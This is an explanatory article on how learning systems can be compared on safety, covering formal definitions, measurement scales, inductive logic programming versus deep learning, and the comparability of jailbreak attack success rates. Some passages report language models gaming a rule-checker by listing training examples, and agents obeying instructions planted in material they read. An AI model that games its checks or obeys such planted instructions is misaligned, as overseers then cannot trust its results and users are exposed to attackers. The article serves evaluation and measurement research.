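# Formal definitions and the quantitative comparison of learning systems on safety

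## What does it take to compare two learning systems on safety?

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting it to data instead of writing its rules by hand. People who build, buy or regulate the results often call one method or system safer than another. For example, they may say that learned rules are safer than neural networks, or that one company's chatbot is safer than a rival's. Such claims are sometimes backed by a number but often rest on description alone, because many of the properties people mean by "safer" have no agreed formal definition. The strength of a claim depends on what is being compared, on which property, and on what sort of number, if any, the property allows.

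In the mid-1990s, a medical research project faced this question while trying to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk ones and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each patient feature a weight and adds the weights up. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.) A rule-learning program was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules, and one rule assigned a lower risk of death to pneumonia patients with a history of asthma.

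That was true in the data because doctors usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have sent home people in serious danger. The team reasoned that the networks had surely learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant patients had also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have rated pregnancy as protective. So the team rejected the networks and used logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma error but could be fixed by changing one weight.

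The meaning of "safer" in that decision is not obvious. The networks ranked patients better, and a badly ranked patient can die. The rules contained a dangerous error, the asthma pattern, but the team was certain that the networks contained it too, so that error alone favoured neither. The team valued the chance to find and remove errors. Whether a pattern counts as an error also depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that a pneumonia model with the asthma pattern is a good model for a health insurer, and needs repair only before doctors use it to choose treatment.

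### The object, the property and the number

A learning system is a training method together with the models it produces, but a claim about the method is different from a claim about one of its models. Flipping the asthma weight in the logistic regression gives a new model from the same method. People can test whether a particular rule list is safer than a particular network, because both are models. The claim that rule learning is safer than neural networks covers every model the two methods would produce, including those trained on data nobody has collected yet. Comparisons between whole families, such as inductive logic programming (which learns logic programs from examples) and deep learning, have the same problem. Formal work tends to address models rather than methods. *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2020) gives logical definitions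 of performance, robustness and fairness for trained classifiers, and explicitly excludes explainability and the properties of learning algorithms. It therefore doesn't cover the hospital team's reason for preferring readable methods, which involves both.

Comparing deployed products also requires accounting for how much people use them. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) built a small test of chatbots on mental-health scenarios involving American teenagers. In the scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each fell short of a good response 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, because the estimate gave OpenAI's platform a 59% share of use and Anthropic's 3%.

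A safety property is a feature of a learning system that people think makes harm less likely. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) lists accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency and interpretability, and leaves the list open. None of these is safety itself. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) insists that safety, in safety engineering, means that a system does not harm its surroundings, and that a system can meet its requirements perfectly and still do harm. In Khlaaf's example, a self-driving car is required to get into the right lane before a turn. The safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another driver to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than two metres per second squared. Khlaaf also wants every safety judgement tied to stated operating conditions.

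A formal definition states a property so exactly that two people who apply it to the same system must reach the same answer. Wing uses the traditional notation M ⊨ P, read "M satisfies P", where M might be a program and P the property that it never deadlocks. For a trained model, she adds the data D on which the claim is supposed to hold, and writes D, M ⊨ P. P could define robustness, for example, by requiring that for every input x in D, and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, the model gives the same answer to x′ as to x. In the hospital, that would mean that no small change in a patient's recorded measurements changes the verdict. Wing warns that some properties, including transparency, have no formal definition yet and may never have one.

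Stating a property is also separate from checking it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI with quantitative safety guarantees, uses a safety specification to describe mathematically which effects are acceptable and a verifier to prove that the AI meets that specification.

It is easy, though, to write an exact definition that has nothing to do with safety. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a definition on which a system misbehaves whenever its response contains the word "hibiscus". Everyone who applies this definition will agree on whether a system misbehaved.

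A metric is a rule that assigns a number to a system for a defined property. One definition can lead to several metrics. For the robustness definition above, one metric is the share of patients whose verdict stays the same at a fixed ε, and another is the average ε at which verdicts first change. These two metrics could rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

A benchmark, narrower still, is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks use attack success rate, the share of harmful test goals on which a judge counts an attack as successful, but each has its own list of goals. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% of them reduce safety to a pass-or-fail rate like this. Inferring that a system "has more of the property" because it "scored higher on the benchmark" involves intermediate steps that are easy to overlook. Chouldechova and colleagues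 note that putting both systems through an identical procedure does not by itself make their scores comparable.

### Specification, robustness and assurance

The usual classification of safety properties comes from DeepMind. The first post on its safety researchers' blog, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini in September 2018, sorted AI safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance (Vika, 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*). According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, specification is about making a system's behaviour match its designer's intentions, robustness is about keeping it within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, and assurance is about whether human operators can analyse and understand it.

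Specifiability, which belongs under specification, is how easily and completely people can state what a system should do in a form the system then follows. Robustness, which has its own heading, is how well a system keeps behaving as intended when its inputs or circumstances change. Verifiability, which belongs under assurance alongside interpretability, is how feasible it is to establish that a system meets a stated specification.

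The pneumonia models had trouble under every heading. The hospital wanted to know the risk a patient would run at home, but the data recorded deaths under the care patients actually got, and nothing in the training accounted for the difference. The rules and the networks shared this specification failure. They also had a robustness problem. The asthma pattern would have held only as long as doctors kept sending asthmatics to intensive care, so a model that changed who got admitted would have removed the condition its accuracy depended on. The readable models had an advantage only on assurance, so the claim that the rules were safer was correct about assurance but not about safety in general.

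Sources can use the same heading and mean different things by it. Wing describes robustness as how sensitive a system's outcome is to a change in the input, while CSET refers to safe limits. A model that answers "low risk" for every patient is as robust as possible in Wing's sense, because its answer never changes with the input, but it fails badly in CSET's sense because it would send dying people home.

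### When half the score means half the harm

Suppose the average toxicity score of a chatbot's replies falls from 0.48 to 0.24. Whether the chatbot is now half as harmful depends on the scale type, meaning which comparisons the numbers support. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) sets out the classification of scale types that the psychologist S. S. Stevens published in 1946. It groups scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning. A comparison reflects the system, rather than the choice of numbers, only if it holds under every such change.

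| Scale type | Permitted rewriting | 0.48 and 0.24 after one such rewriting | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any increasing function | squared: 0.23 and 0.06 | the score fell |
| Interval | multiply by a positive number, add a constant | doubled, plus one: 1.96 and 1.48 | the score fell, and the size of the fall relative to other falls |
| Ratio | multiply by a positive number | times 100: 48 and 24 | all of that, and "half" |

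If a new score is half the old one, squaring both scores makes it a quarter, and doubling both and adding one can make it about three quarters. If the scale is only ordinal or interval, these ratios are as valid as "half", so none of the three is worth reporting.

The Kelvin and Rankine temperature scales differ only in their unit, so "twice as hot" means the same in both. It means different things in Celsius and Fahrenheit, which put zero at different temperatures. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) uses this contrast to check a proposed scale of AI ability. If the scale is a ratio scale, abilities measured against different reference machines should be proportional, with no offset.

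Perspective API, a widely used automatic toxicity scorer, returns a probability. QCRI's *Perspective API* page explains that a higher probability means a reader is more likely to perceive the comment as belonging to the category in question. Probabilities have a true zero, so if the scores are accurate, a comment scored 0.24 is half as likely to be perceived as toxic as one scored 0.48. It is half as harmful only if harm rises in proportion to perceived toxicity, which somebody would have to show. Yu and colleagues make this complaint with nearly the same figures (0.48 and 0.23), saying that nobody has validated the scale against what happens to users. They add that even a plain failure rate is proportional to some quantities and not others. Doubling the failure rate on extremist prompts doubles the expected number of harmful replies, but the damage may far more than double, because some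 harms spread.

Severity of harm is mostly ordinal. *AI Harmonics* (2025) defends keeping it that way because the distance between a psychological, a financial and a physical harm may have no meaningful size. In practice, people assign grades and then average them. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), most rubrics for evaluating AI agents use ordinal grades such as 1 to 5, including for safety. A system with grades of 1 and 5 averages 3, as does a system with two 3s. If the top grade is relabelled as 10, which an ordinal scale permits, the first system's average rises to 5.5 while the second's remains 3. Of the 210 benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

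Stronger scales are possible with effort. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) ties the difficulty levels of test items to how rare a correct answer is among people, with each level representing a tenfold change, and treats the result as a ratio scale. But that scale measures how demanding a task is, and there is no equally well-developed scale for safety.

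### Comparing without a number

A qualitative comparison can still give a partial order, which ranks some pairs of systems and leaves others unranked. Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the pneumonia datasets with a newer kind of model, which adds up a readable curve for each patient feature and a few for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, which pool many decision trees and are hard to read. The newer model is both more accurate and more readable than the forests, so it can be ranked above them without a unit of readability. It is also more readable than the 1990s neural network, but less accurate, since the network's AUC on this dataset was about 0.02 above logistic regression's 0.843. Those two stay unranked until somebody decides how much accuracy to give up for a given gain in readability. Perrier expects this to be common in AI, where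 one system is better at some tasks and worse at others, and a single ranking from worst to best may not exist.

Description can also prove that a failure exists. Chouldechova and colleagues use "existence proof" for one role of red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. One bad output refutes the claim that a system never produces such outputs, but it does not show how often they occur or that a rival system is free of them. The asthma rule was this kind of proof, and logistic regression turned out to have the same fault. The team was sure that the neural networks had it too, but only inferred this from the rules. Counting the faults people could see in the models themselves would have favoured the networks only because nobody could read them.

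The rules did not show everything either, since none of them included chest pain or heart disease. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that researchers noticed the data made those conditions look protective as well only when they looked at the newer readable model. They now believe the 1990s network had learned that too.

### Four tests for a metric

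Anyone who proposes a number for a safety property has to answer four questions about it.

1. Is its statement exact, so that two people applying it to the same system get the same result?
2. Can people compute it on real systems, at the size in which those systems come?
3. Does it mean the same thing across different kinds of system?
4. Does it track real failures?

A measure can pass one test and fail another. The hibiscus count is exact, is trivial to compute and means the same thing for any system that produces text, but it does not track real failures. A definition that begins "for every input" may be exact but impossible to compute, since, as Wing observes, nobody can try infinitely many inputs one at a time. The number of rules is a fair measure of a rule list's size, but a neural network has no rules to count. The judgments of a panel of doctors about which of two models is easier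 to follow might track real failures fairly well, but two panels might disagree.

AUC has an exact formula, is quick to compute, and applies to both rule lists and neural networks because it depends only on how a model ranks the patients. But it fails on the last question, at least for a hospital deciding whom to admit. The test patients came from the same dataset as the training patients, so the asthmatics among them had also received intensive care and tended to survive. Learning the association between asthma and survival therefore raised a model's AUC. Flipping the asthma weight made logistic regression fit to use on patients, but it would probably have lowered the model's AUC.

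## What could be compared when logic-based learning was set against deep learning?

The pneumonia team compared particular models on one medical task. In *Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming*, Leech, Schoots and Skalse (2020) examined the much wider claim that symbolic AI, which works with explicit statements and rules, is safer than neural networks. They compared one symbolic method, inductive logic programming (ILP), with deep learning on six properties, working from Ortega and Maini's headings of specification, robustness and assurance. They themselves formalised two of the six properties, robustness to input change and editing after training. They presented the result at the SafeAI workshop in 2021.

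### Learning a rule from four people

Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive logic programming at 30*, introduce ILP with a toy problem about who is happy. The system starts with background knowledge, a list of facts:

- lego_builder(alice), lego_builder(bob)
- estate_agent(claire), estate_agent(dave)
- enjoys_lego(alice), enjoys_lego(claire)

Names like lego_builder are predicates, which stand for properties or relations. The system usually treats anything the list leaves out as false, so Bob doesn't enjoy Lego. It also receives one positive example, happy(alice), and three negative ones, happy(bob), happy(claire) and happy(dave). It then searches for rules that, together with the background, imply the positive example and none of the negative ones. Here it can learn:

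happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A)

This means that A is happy if A is a Lego builder and enjoys Lego. A neural network trained on the same four people would produce a table of numerical weights instead.

Without restrictions there are infinitely many candidate rules, so users narrow the search. They might specify which predicates a rule may contain or how many conditions it may have. With a limit of one condition per rule, the system could never find the rule above.

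### What each claim rested on

| Property | ILP | Deep learning | Basis of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of specification | users add the specification to the background as a logical statement | most methods only penalise violations during training | definitions of consistency for ILP, description for deep learning |
| Robustness to input change | renaming predicates or repeating examples leaves the output the same | small changes often matter little, but adversarial ones can matter a lot | a definition and an argument for ILP, description for deep learning |
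| Control over inductive bias | users set the predicates, rule length and search order | users choose the architecture, but nobody understands the preference for simple solutions well | description |
| Verification | hard in the worst case, often easy in practice | hard in the worst case, feasible in practice only up to a certain size | complexity theorems, plus reports from practice |
| Editing after training | users add or remove rules | users have little control over what else changes | a definition of the task, description of its difficulty |
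| Transparency | people can read the model and follow the learning steps | people need separate explanation methods | one study with 16 participants, otherwise description |

Specification comes closest to a guarantee. Leech and colleagues call a model M weakly consistent with background B if M and B together don't imply a contradiction (B ∧ M ⊭ False). M is strongly consistent if there is still no contradiction when the positive examples E⁺ are added (B ∧ M ∧ E⁺ ⊭ False). To impose a specification, the user writes it in first-order logic and adds it to B.

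Suppose nobody had recorded whether Claire is happy. The shortest rule that fits the other three people is happy(A) :- enjoys_lego(A). If the user has added "no estate agent is happy" to the background, that rule leads to a contradiction, because it implies that Claire, an estate agent, is happy. The system then has to find a different rule, such as the original one with two conditions.

This works only because the background includes an estate agent who enjoys Lego. Without her, the shorter rule would contradict nothing, and the system could learn it and then violate the specification when the rule was applied to such a person. Consistency with a specification is weaker than a proof that every future output will satisfy it. Leech and colleagues also note that probabilistic ILP can violate even weak consistency, and that systems that tolerate noisy data are only biased towards specifications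 that users give as examples. Some specifications, including human values, are also hard to write in logic at all.

Inductive bias means the assumptions a learner uses to get from a finite set of examples to a general model. The comparison lists the controls each method offers over this bias but doesn't measure how much control they provide in total. Counting the controls wouldn't show which method is safer, since more control isn't always safer. Leech and colleagues warn that heavily customising the bias comes close to writing the solution by hand, takes expert labour and can exclude good solutions.

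Verification is NP-hard for both inductive logic programming (ILP) and deep learning, meaning that no known method is fast on every case, so the theorems don't favour either approach. ILP's claimed advantage is practical and applies mainly to specifications in Datalog, a restricted logic language.

On transparency, the 16-person study found that people given a learned program could apply a concept they had been unable to work out themselves, though complexity made this harder. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) later tested explanations generated from learned rules for a disguised version of noughts and crosses. People given these explanations did better than unaided learners when the rules were short and easy to apply, but worse when the rules were too complex, so a model written in logic is not necessarily understandable.

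### Robustness when the training data change

The robustness definition given earlier, with its small change ε to a patient's measurements, concerns a trained model. Leech and colleagues define robustness for the learner, the procedure that turns a dataset into a model. Their definition has three parts:

1. Two datasets are similar to the extent that the same hypotheses are compatible with both, with each hypothesis weighted by its complexity.
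2. Two hypotheses are similar if they are very likely to agree on a randomly sampled case.
3. A learner L is robust if similar datasets lead it to similar hypotheses. The parameters r_D and r_M set how similar the datasets and the models have to be.

One way to write the third part is that sim(D, D′) ≥ r_D must imply sim(L(D), L(D′)) ≥ r_M.

Under this heading, they say that deep learning networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs. That term usually refers to inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a trained model fail. If that is what it means here, the two claims can't be compared, because the ILP claim is about changes to training data and the deep learning claim is about changes to a trained model's inputs.

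If someone renames lego_builder to p1 and enjoys_lego to p2 throughout the toy problem, the system learns happy(A) :- p1(A), p2(A), which picks out the same people, because the search doesn't depend on what the names mean in English. Repeating an example doesn't change the result either. The order of the examples can matter, because some systems, such as Metagol, stop at the first consistent hypothesis they find.

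Suppose someone changes Dave's label from unhappy to happy. The only recorded fact about Dave is that he is an estate agent, and Claire is one too. If rules can't name individuals or use "not", any rule that makes Dave happy also makes Claire happy, and she is a negative example. A learner that must fit every example therefore has no solution, although a one-line rule worked before the change. Changing Claire's label instead would have produced the rule happy(A) :- enjoys_lego(A).

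How robust ILP is to a changed label depends on the system. *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* (2018) describes a method that adds a penalty for each example a hypothesis fails to cover. A system like that could keep the original rule and accept the penalty for Dave, unless the user had made that penalty infinite.

If "compatible" means fitting every example, no hypothesis is compatible with both datasets, because it would have to make Dave both happy and unhappy. The two sets of compatible hypotheses don't overlap, so the datasets count as completely different, and a learner can respond to them in completely different ways and still count as robust. The same would be true if one record among ten thousand patients were mislabelled. A hospital would want a learner to withstand that error, but this reading of the definition doesn't require it.

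### Choices to make before scoring a neural network

Deleting an example is a milder change. Without Claire's example, two single rules fit the data: one requires only enjoying Lego, and the other also requires being a Lego builder. With her example, only the second fits. The similarity of the two datasets can be defined as the total weight of the rules that fit both, divided by the total weight of the rules that fit at least one.

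If both rules count equally, the similarity is 1/2. If each condition halves a rule's weight, the rules weigh 1/2 and 1/4, and the similarity is (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. With the threshold r_D at 0.4, the datasets are similar only under the first weighting. A learner that always picks the shortest rule gives different outputs on the two datasets, which can count against it only under that weighting.

How often the two rules' outputs agree depends on who is sampled, because the rules disagree only about estate agents who enjoy Lego. They agree 98% of the time in a town where 2% of people fit that description, but 40% of the time in a town where 60% do. With r_M at 0.9, the same learner passes in the first town and fails in the second.

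A neural network would need the same decisions, and some are harder to make:

- **Distance between datasets.** Endlessly many settings of a network's weights can fit the same four people, and many of them give identical answers on everyone else. Somebody has to decide whether those count as one hypothesis or many, and how well a network must fit the data to be compatible with it.
- **Weighting.** A rule's conditions are easy to count, but networks have no agreed equivalent. Possible substitutes include the size of the weights and the length of a compressed description, and these could rank networks differently.
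- **Distribution.** Both systems have to face the same sampled cases, including any cases that only one of them can take as input.
- **Randomness.** Training usually starts from random weights, so two runs on identical data can produce different models. The score could hold the starting weights fixed or average over many runs, and the results may differ.

The comparison also depends on the type of network. An ordinary classifier trained on the happiness table receives the numbers but not the column headings, so renaming a column can't affect it. ILP's robustness to renaming is therefore an advantage only over networks that take the names as input, as language models do.

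Logicians have an exact notion of equivalence that avoids most of these choices. Sakama and Inoue (2010), in *Inductive equivalence in clausal logic and nonmonotonic logic programming*, call two background theories inductively equivalent if they induce the same hypotheses for any observation. This is a yes-or-no test, so it can't show that two theories are nearly equivalent.

### Editing a model without retraining it

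Leech and colleagues define editing as finding a model M′ that has a desired property s, without rerunning the learner and ideally staying as close as possible to the original model M. In a logic program, the editor can often just add s as another clause, which they note is the smallest possible rewrite, provided the result is still consistent. *Inductive Logic Programming*, an introduction to the field, explains that such edits are predictable because the order of clauses makes no difference in pure clausal logic, so adding or deleting one has a clear effect on how general the program is. In the toy problem, adding a rule can only increase the number of happy people, and adding a condition to a rule can only reduce it.

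An editor can make every Lego builder happy by adding one clause. To ensure that no Lego builder under 18 is happy, the editor has to add an age condition to the old rule. Adding only a prohibition would create a contradiction, because the old rule would still make a 16-year-old builder who enjoys Lego happy.

"As close as possible" also needs a distance, and a small change to a rule can alter more verdicts than a large one. Deleting enjoys_lego(A) removes a single condition but changes the verdict on every builder who dislikes Lego, while adding fifty clauses that each name one person changes at most fifty verdicts. A network has no clauses to count, so a comparison between the two kinds of system would have to use changed verdicts, which again requires a distribution of cases. *Editing Boolean Classifiers* takes a more general approach, using principles from the theory of rational belief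 revision: the new information must hold after the edit, the result must stay consistent, and the edit should change as little as possible. These principles don't depend on clauses or weights, so they could apply to both kinds of system once "as little as possible" is defined.

The claim that deep learning is harder to edit is plausible, but it rests on a qualitative description of networks as black boxes in which further training gives little control over what else changes. People can also edit some models that aren't logic programs. The pneumonia team's logistic regression was easy to repair because each of its weights had a known meaning.

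### Symbolic data and competitive performance

Leech and colleagues acknowledge a large restriction on these advantages. ILP's transparency helps only where the data are already symbolic, like the facts about Alice and Bob. Photographs are not encoded as predicates, and in computer vision learned concepts did better than hand-coded ones. Leech and colleagues also doubt that rules can capture most of the concepts people use, which seem to depend on continuous features and on similarity to remembered examples.

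They thought people were unlikely to adopt inductive logic programming (ILP) unless it performed competitively. Deep learning had already taken over areas where ILP once did well, such as chemistry and protein structure prediction. They thought this shift might understate ILP's potential, since they counted about 130 ILP researchers worldwide, compared with about 420 at a single deep learning lab. Systems that combined ILP with deep learning tended to lose the properties that made ILP attractive.

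They proposed using ILP to write specifications. People would supply examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, ILP would turn them into readable rules, and people would check and edit the rules before passing them to another learning system. The rules could survive that transfer intact, but the second system might still not follow them, especially if it is only penalised for breaking them.

### Later tests with renamed problems

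Leech and colleagues also suggested measuring robustness empirically, by generating ILP problems at known distances from each other, running a learner on them, and measuring the distances between the hypotheses it returned. The closest later experiment appears to be in *ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026), though it covers only renaming. They modified Popper, a leading ILP system, so that a language model proposes the rules. A conventional logic engine still checks each proposal against the examples and reports what went wrong.

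Three language models attempted 30 standard inductive logic programming (ILP) tasks, once with the original predicate names and once with meaningless ones such as p1. All three solved every task both times, but they needed more rounds of proposing and checking with the meaningless names.

| Language model | Rounds with original names | Rounds with meaningless names | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.53 times |
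| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.67 times |
| GPT 5.4 Pro | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.36 times |

Popper didn't need a second run with meaningless names, because its search doesn't depend on names. The language models could manage without the original names but made some use of them. The experiment recorded success and effort, whereas the proposed test would measure whether the hypotheses learned with each set of names agree on new cases. On one game-playing task, Gemini's solution had 8 literals (the basic statements in a rule) with the original names and 18 with the meaningless ones. Both programs fit the given examples, but they may not agree on other cases.

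In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) renamed objects instead of predicates, after the model had answered. In their tasks, the model has to find a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, which a checker accepts if it tests only the given trains. Renaming the trains, for example from train0 to t1, makes such a list fail but doesn't affect a genuine rule. GPT-5-mini produced no such lists at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. The GPT-4 family and Ministral produced none.

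The team then trained two copies of a model that differed only in the checker used to reward them. The copy whose checker ignored renaming learned to exploit its checker, while the copy whose checker tested answers on renamed objects did not. Testing answers on renamed objects is a usable measure of one kind of robustness, with an exact pass condition. It applies to any system that outputs logical rules, but most neural networks do not.

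*ALBI* also changes how the 2021 comparison looks. On these tasks the language models matched Popper's success rate but were much slower, averaging 334 to 1,632 seconds per task against Popper's 82. The language models also output logic programs, which people can read, check and edit regardless of what kind of system wrote them, so a neural method can share these advantages.

Logic-based learning and deep learning still differed in control over inductive bias, which is a property of the method. Popper builds its rules only from what the user has declared. GPT 5.4 Pro used an undeclared list notation in its solutions to 9 of the 10 program-writing tasks with the original names, Gemini in 1 of the 10, and Claude in none.

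## Why do safety scores fail to compare without a shared definition?

Renaming the trains gave a usable measure because everyone could say exactly what passing meant. Most published safety scores don't define passing this precisely, yet people use them to rank systems. The case for settling the definition first rests partly on what a number can represent and partly on what has gone wrong with loosely defined scores.

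### An order for the numbers to follow

The theoretical argument comes from the representational theory of measurement, which Perrier wants AI researchers to adopt. In this theory, measurement starts with a set of objects and a relation between them, and the numbers come later. To measure length, people first need a way to tell that one rod is at least as long as another, such as laying them side by side. A rule f that gives each rod a number then measures length only if it preserves that order:

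a ≽ b if and only if f(a) ≥ f(b)

For safety, a and b are AI systems and ≽ means "at least as safe as". Assigning numbers to systems is easy, but nobody can check whether the numbers are right until somebody states what makes one system at least as safe as another. Without that definition, there is no order to compare the numbers with.

Even a clearly stated relation may have no numbers that fit it. Numbers can't go round in a circle: if f(a) is greater than f(b), and f(b) is greater than f(c), then f(a) is greater than f(c). Some natural meanings of "safer" break this rule. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested the same 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on three benchmarks for agents, which are AI models that can use tools such as email. In R-Judge, the model reads records of what agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an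 agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Three of the models scored as follows, with higher numbers safer:

| Model | R-Judge: harmless records recognised | InjecAgent: planted instructions resisted | AgentHarm: harmful tasks left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
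| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

If "safer" means "better on most of these tests", then Gemini is safer than GPT-4o (first and third tests), GPT-4o is safer than Claude (first and second), and Claude is safer than Gemini (second and third). These comparisons form a cycle, so no single score for each model can represent all three.

An average does rank the models, but by a different relation, which depends on the weights. With equal weights, Gemini comes first. If InjecAgent counts twice, GPT-4o comes first, and if AgentHarm counts three times, Claude does. Nothing in the table favours one set of weights over another, so somebody has to decide which harms matter and how much, and that decision is a large part of defining "safer".

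Few safety scores come with all four things that Perrier suggests should be declared with any published measurement: the systems it covers, the kind of numbers it uses, the rule that links the systems to the numbers, and the changes to the numbers that would preserve their meaning.

Defining safety as whatever the benchmark measures is a consistent reply to this argument, but it makes the scores much less useful. Perrier connects this view, operationalism, with the physicist Percy Bridgman. Under operationalism, two benchmarks would measure different things even if both had "safety" in their names, and a buyer could learn nothing about harm outside the test from a high score on either.

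### One response or the best of 392

Chouldechova and colleagues apply similar reasoning to attack success rates, starting with a medical comparison. Suppose 65% of patients survive for two years on a new treatment and 40% survive for three years on the standard one. These figures don't show that the new treatment is better. Enrolling more patients wouldn't help, because it would only give more precise estimates of two different quantities. The quantity a score is meant to estimate is called its estimand, and these two scores have different estimands.

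They set two conditions which, if both hold, allow a meaningful comparison of attack success rates:

1. The estimands are comparable, so that a difference between them would support the claim somebody wants to make.
2. Each rate is a valid measurement of its estimand.

To define what an attack success rate estimates, researchers must specify which responses count as harmful, which harmful goals the attacker might have, and what knowledge and resources the attacker has. They must also specify how the results of several attempts combine into one verdict for each goal. Two studies that differ on any of these can report different quantities under the same name.

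Their main example is a published comparison of two methods for getting Llama 2 13B Chat, a chatbot from Meta, to comply with harmful requests. The study reported a success rate of 31% for an existing method and 89% for a new one, and concluded that the new one was more effective. But the researchers judged a single response to each request for the existing method, while for the new one they generated 392 responses (8 under each of 49 settings) and judged only the one that a scoring program picked as most promising.

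To see how much this matters, suppose every response to a request has a 1% chance of being harmful. An attacker who gets one response succeeds 1% of the time. The chance that at least one of 392 responses is harmful is

1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98

The rate rises from 1% to 98% even though neither the model nor the chance per response changes. The new method might still be better than the old one, but 31% and 89% are not evidence that it is.

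Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own version on the 7B and 13B sizes of the same chatbot, with 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under almost every setting, but the rate for the best of 49 varied widely and was highest under the settings that made responses most random.

In an extreme case, one model might always comply with 20 of the 100 requests and never with the other 80, while another has a 20% chance of complying with any request each time it is asked. If each request is tried once, both comply with 20% of requests on average. If each is tried 49 times, the first model still complies with only 20 requests, but the second complies at least once with almost all of them. Which model is safer depends on whether the danger comes from people who ask once or from people who keep trying, and more data can't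 settle that without a definition of "safer".

Repetition may also explain much of the apparent success of elaborate attack methods. When the team sent 160 plain requests to the 7B model 50 times each, 83% of the requests produced at least one response that counted as harmful. An earlier study with the same requests and about 50 tries had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on that model, and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

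Arithmetic can't reliably repair such comparisons afterwards. According to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), if each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. But VentureBeat says Anthropic reported that planted instructions got past Claude Opus 4.6 on 17.8% of single attempts when the model was operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards, and that the figure reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The formula predicts practically 100%. The chance of success must therefore vary from case to case, or the attempts must depend on each other, so the second figure couldn't have been calculated from the first alone.

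In a restricted coding environment, the same attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed all 200 times. The model's attack success rate therefore depends on the environment and the number of attempts, and a rival's figure is comparable only if both are similar. Developers don't coordinate these conditions. VentureBeat compared what four of them had published about planted instructions by mid-2026. Anthropic covered four kinds of environment and several numbers of attempts, while OpenAI gave one score for one kind. Meta used a public benchmark of 97 tasks, and Google published no figures, so nobody could rank the four from those documents.

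### Unequal scores for equally safe systems

The second condition can fail even when two studies agree on everything above. A judge, usually another AI model, decides which responses count as harmful, and judges make mistakes. Let α be the true share of attacks that succeed. Let TPR (true positive rate) be the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and FPR (false positive rate) the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. With one response per request, the expected score is

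E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Suppose two systems are equally safe, with α = 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. It makes different kinds of mistakes on them, though. On the first system, it flags 90% of the harmful responses and 30% of the harmless ones. On the second, it flags 76% and 16%. The expected scores are:

- First system: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60
- Second system: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

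The second system looks considerably safer, but it would still look safer even if it were much worse, because its expected score reaches 0.60 only when its true rate is about 73%.

The formula can also be written as FPR + (TPR − FPR) · α. If the judge has the same error rates for both systems and flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones, the less safe system has the higher expected score, but the scores don't support a statement like "half as unsafe". If the error rates differ between systems, the less safe system can have the lower expected score. Researchers who know the error rates for each system can solve the equation for α, but Chouldechova and colleagues say that studies of attacks on chatbots rarely check the judge separately on each system.

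There is some evidence that judges treat systems differently. For example, two judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's particular way of responding safely as compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Other researchers have found that judges built on a language model favour that model's output.

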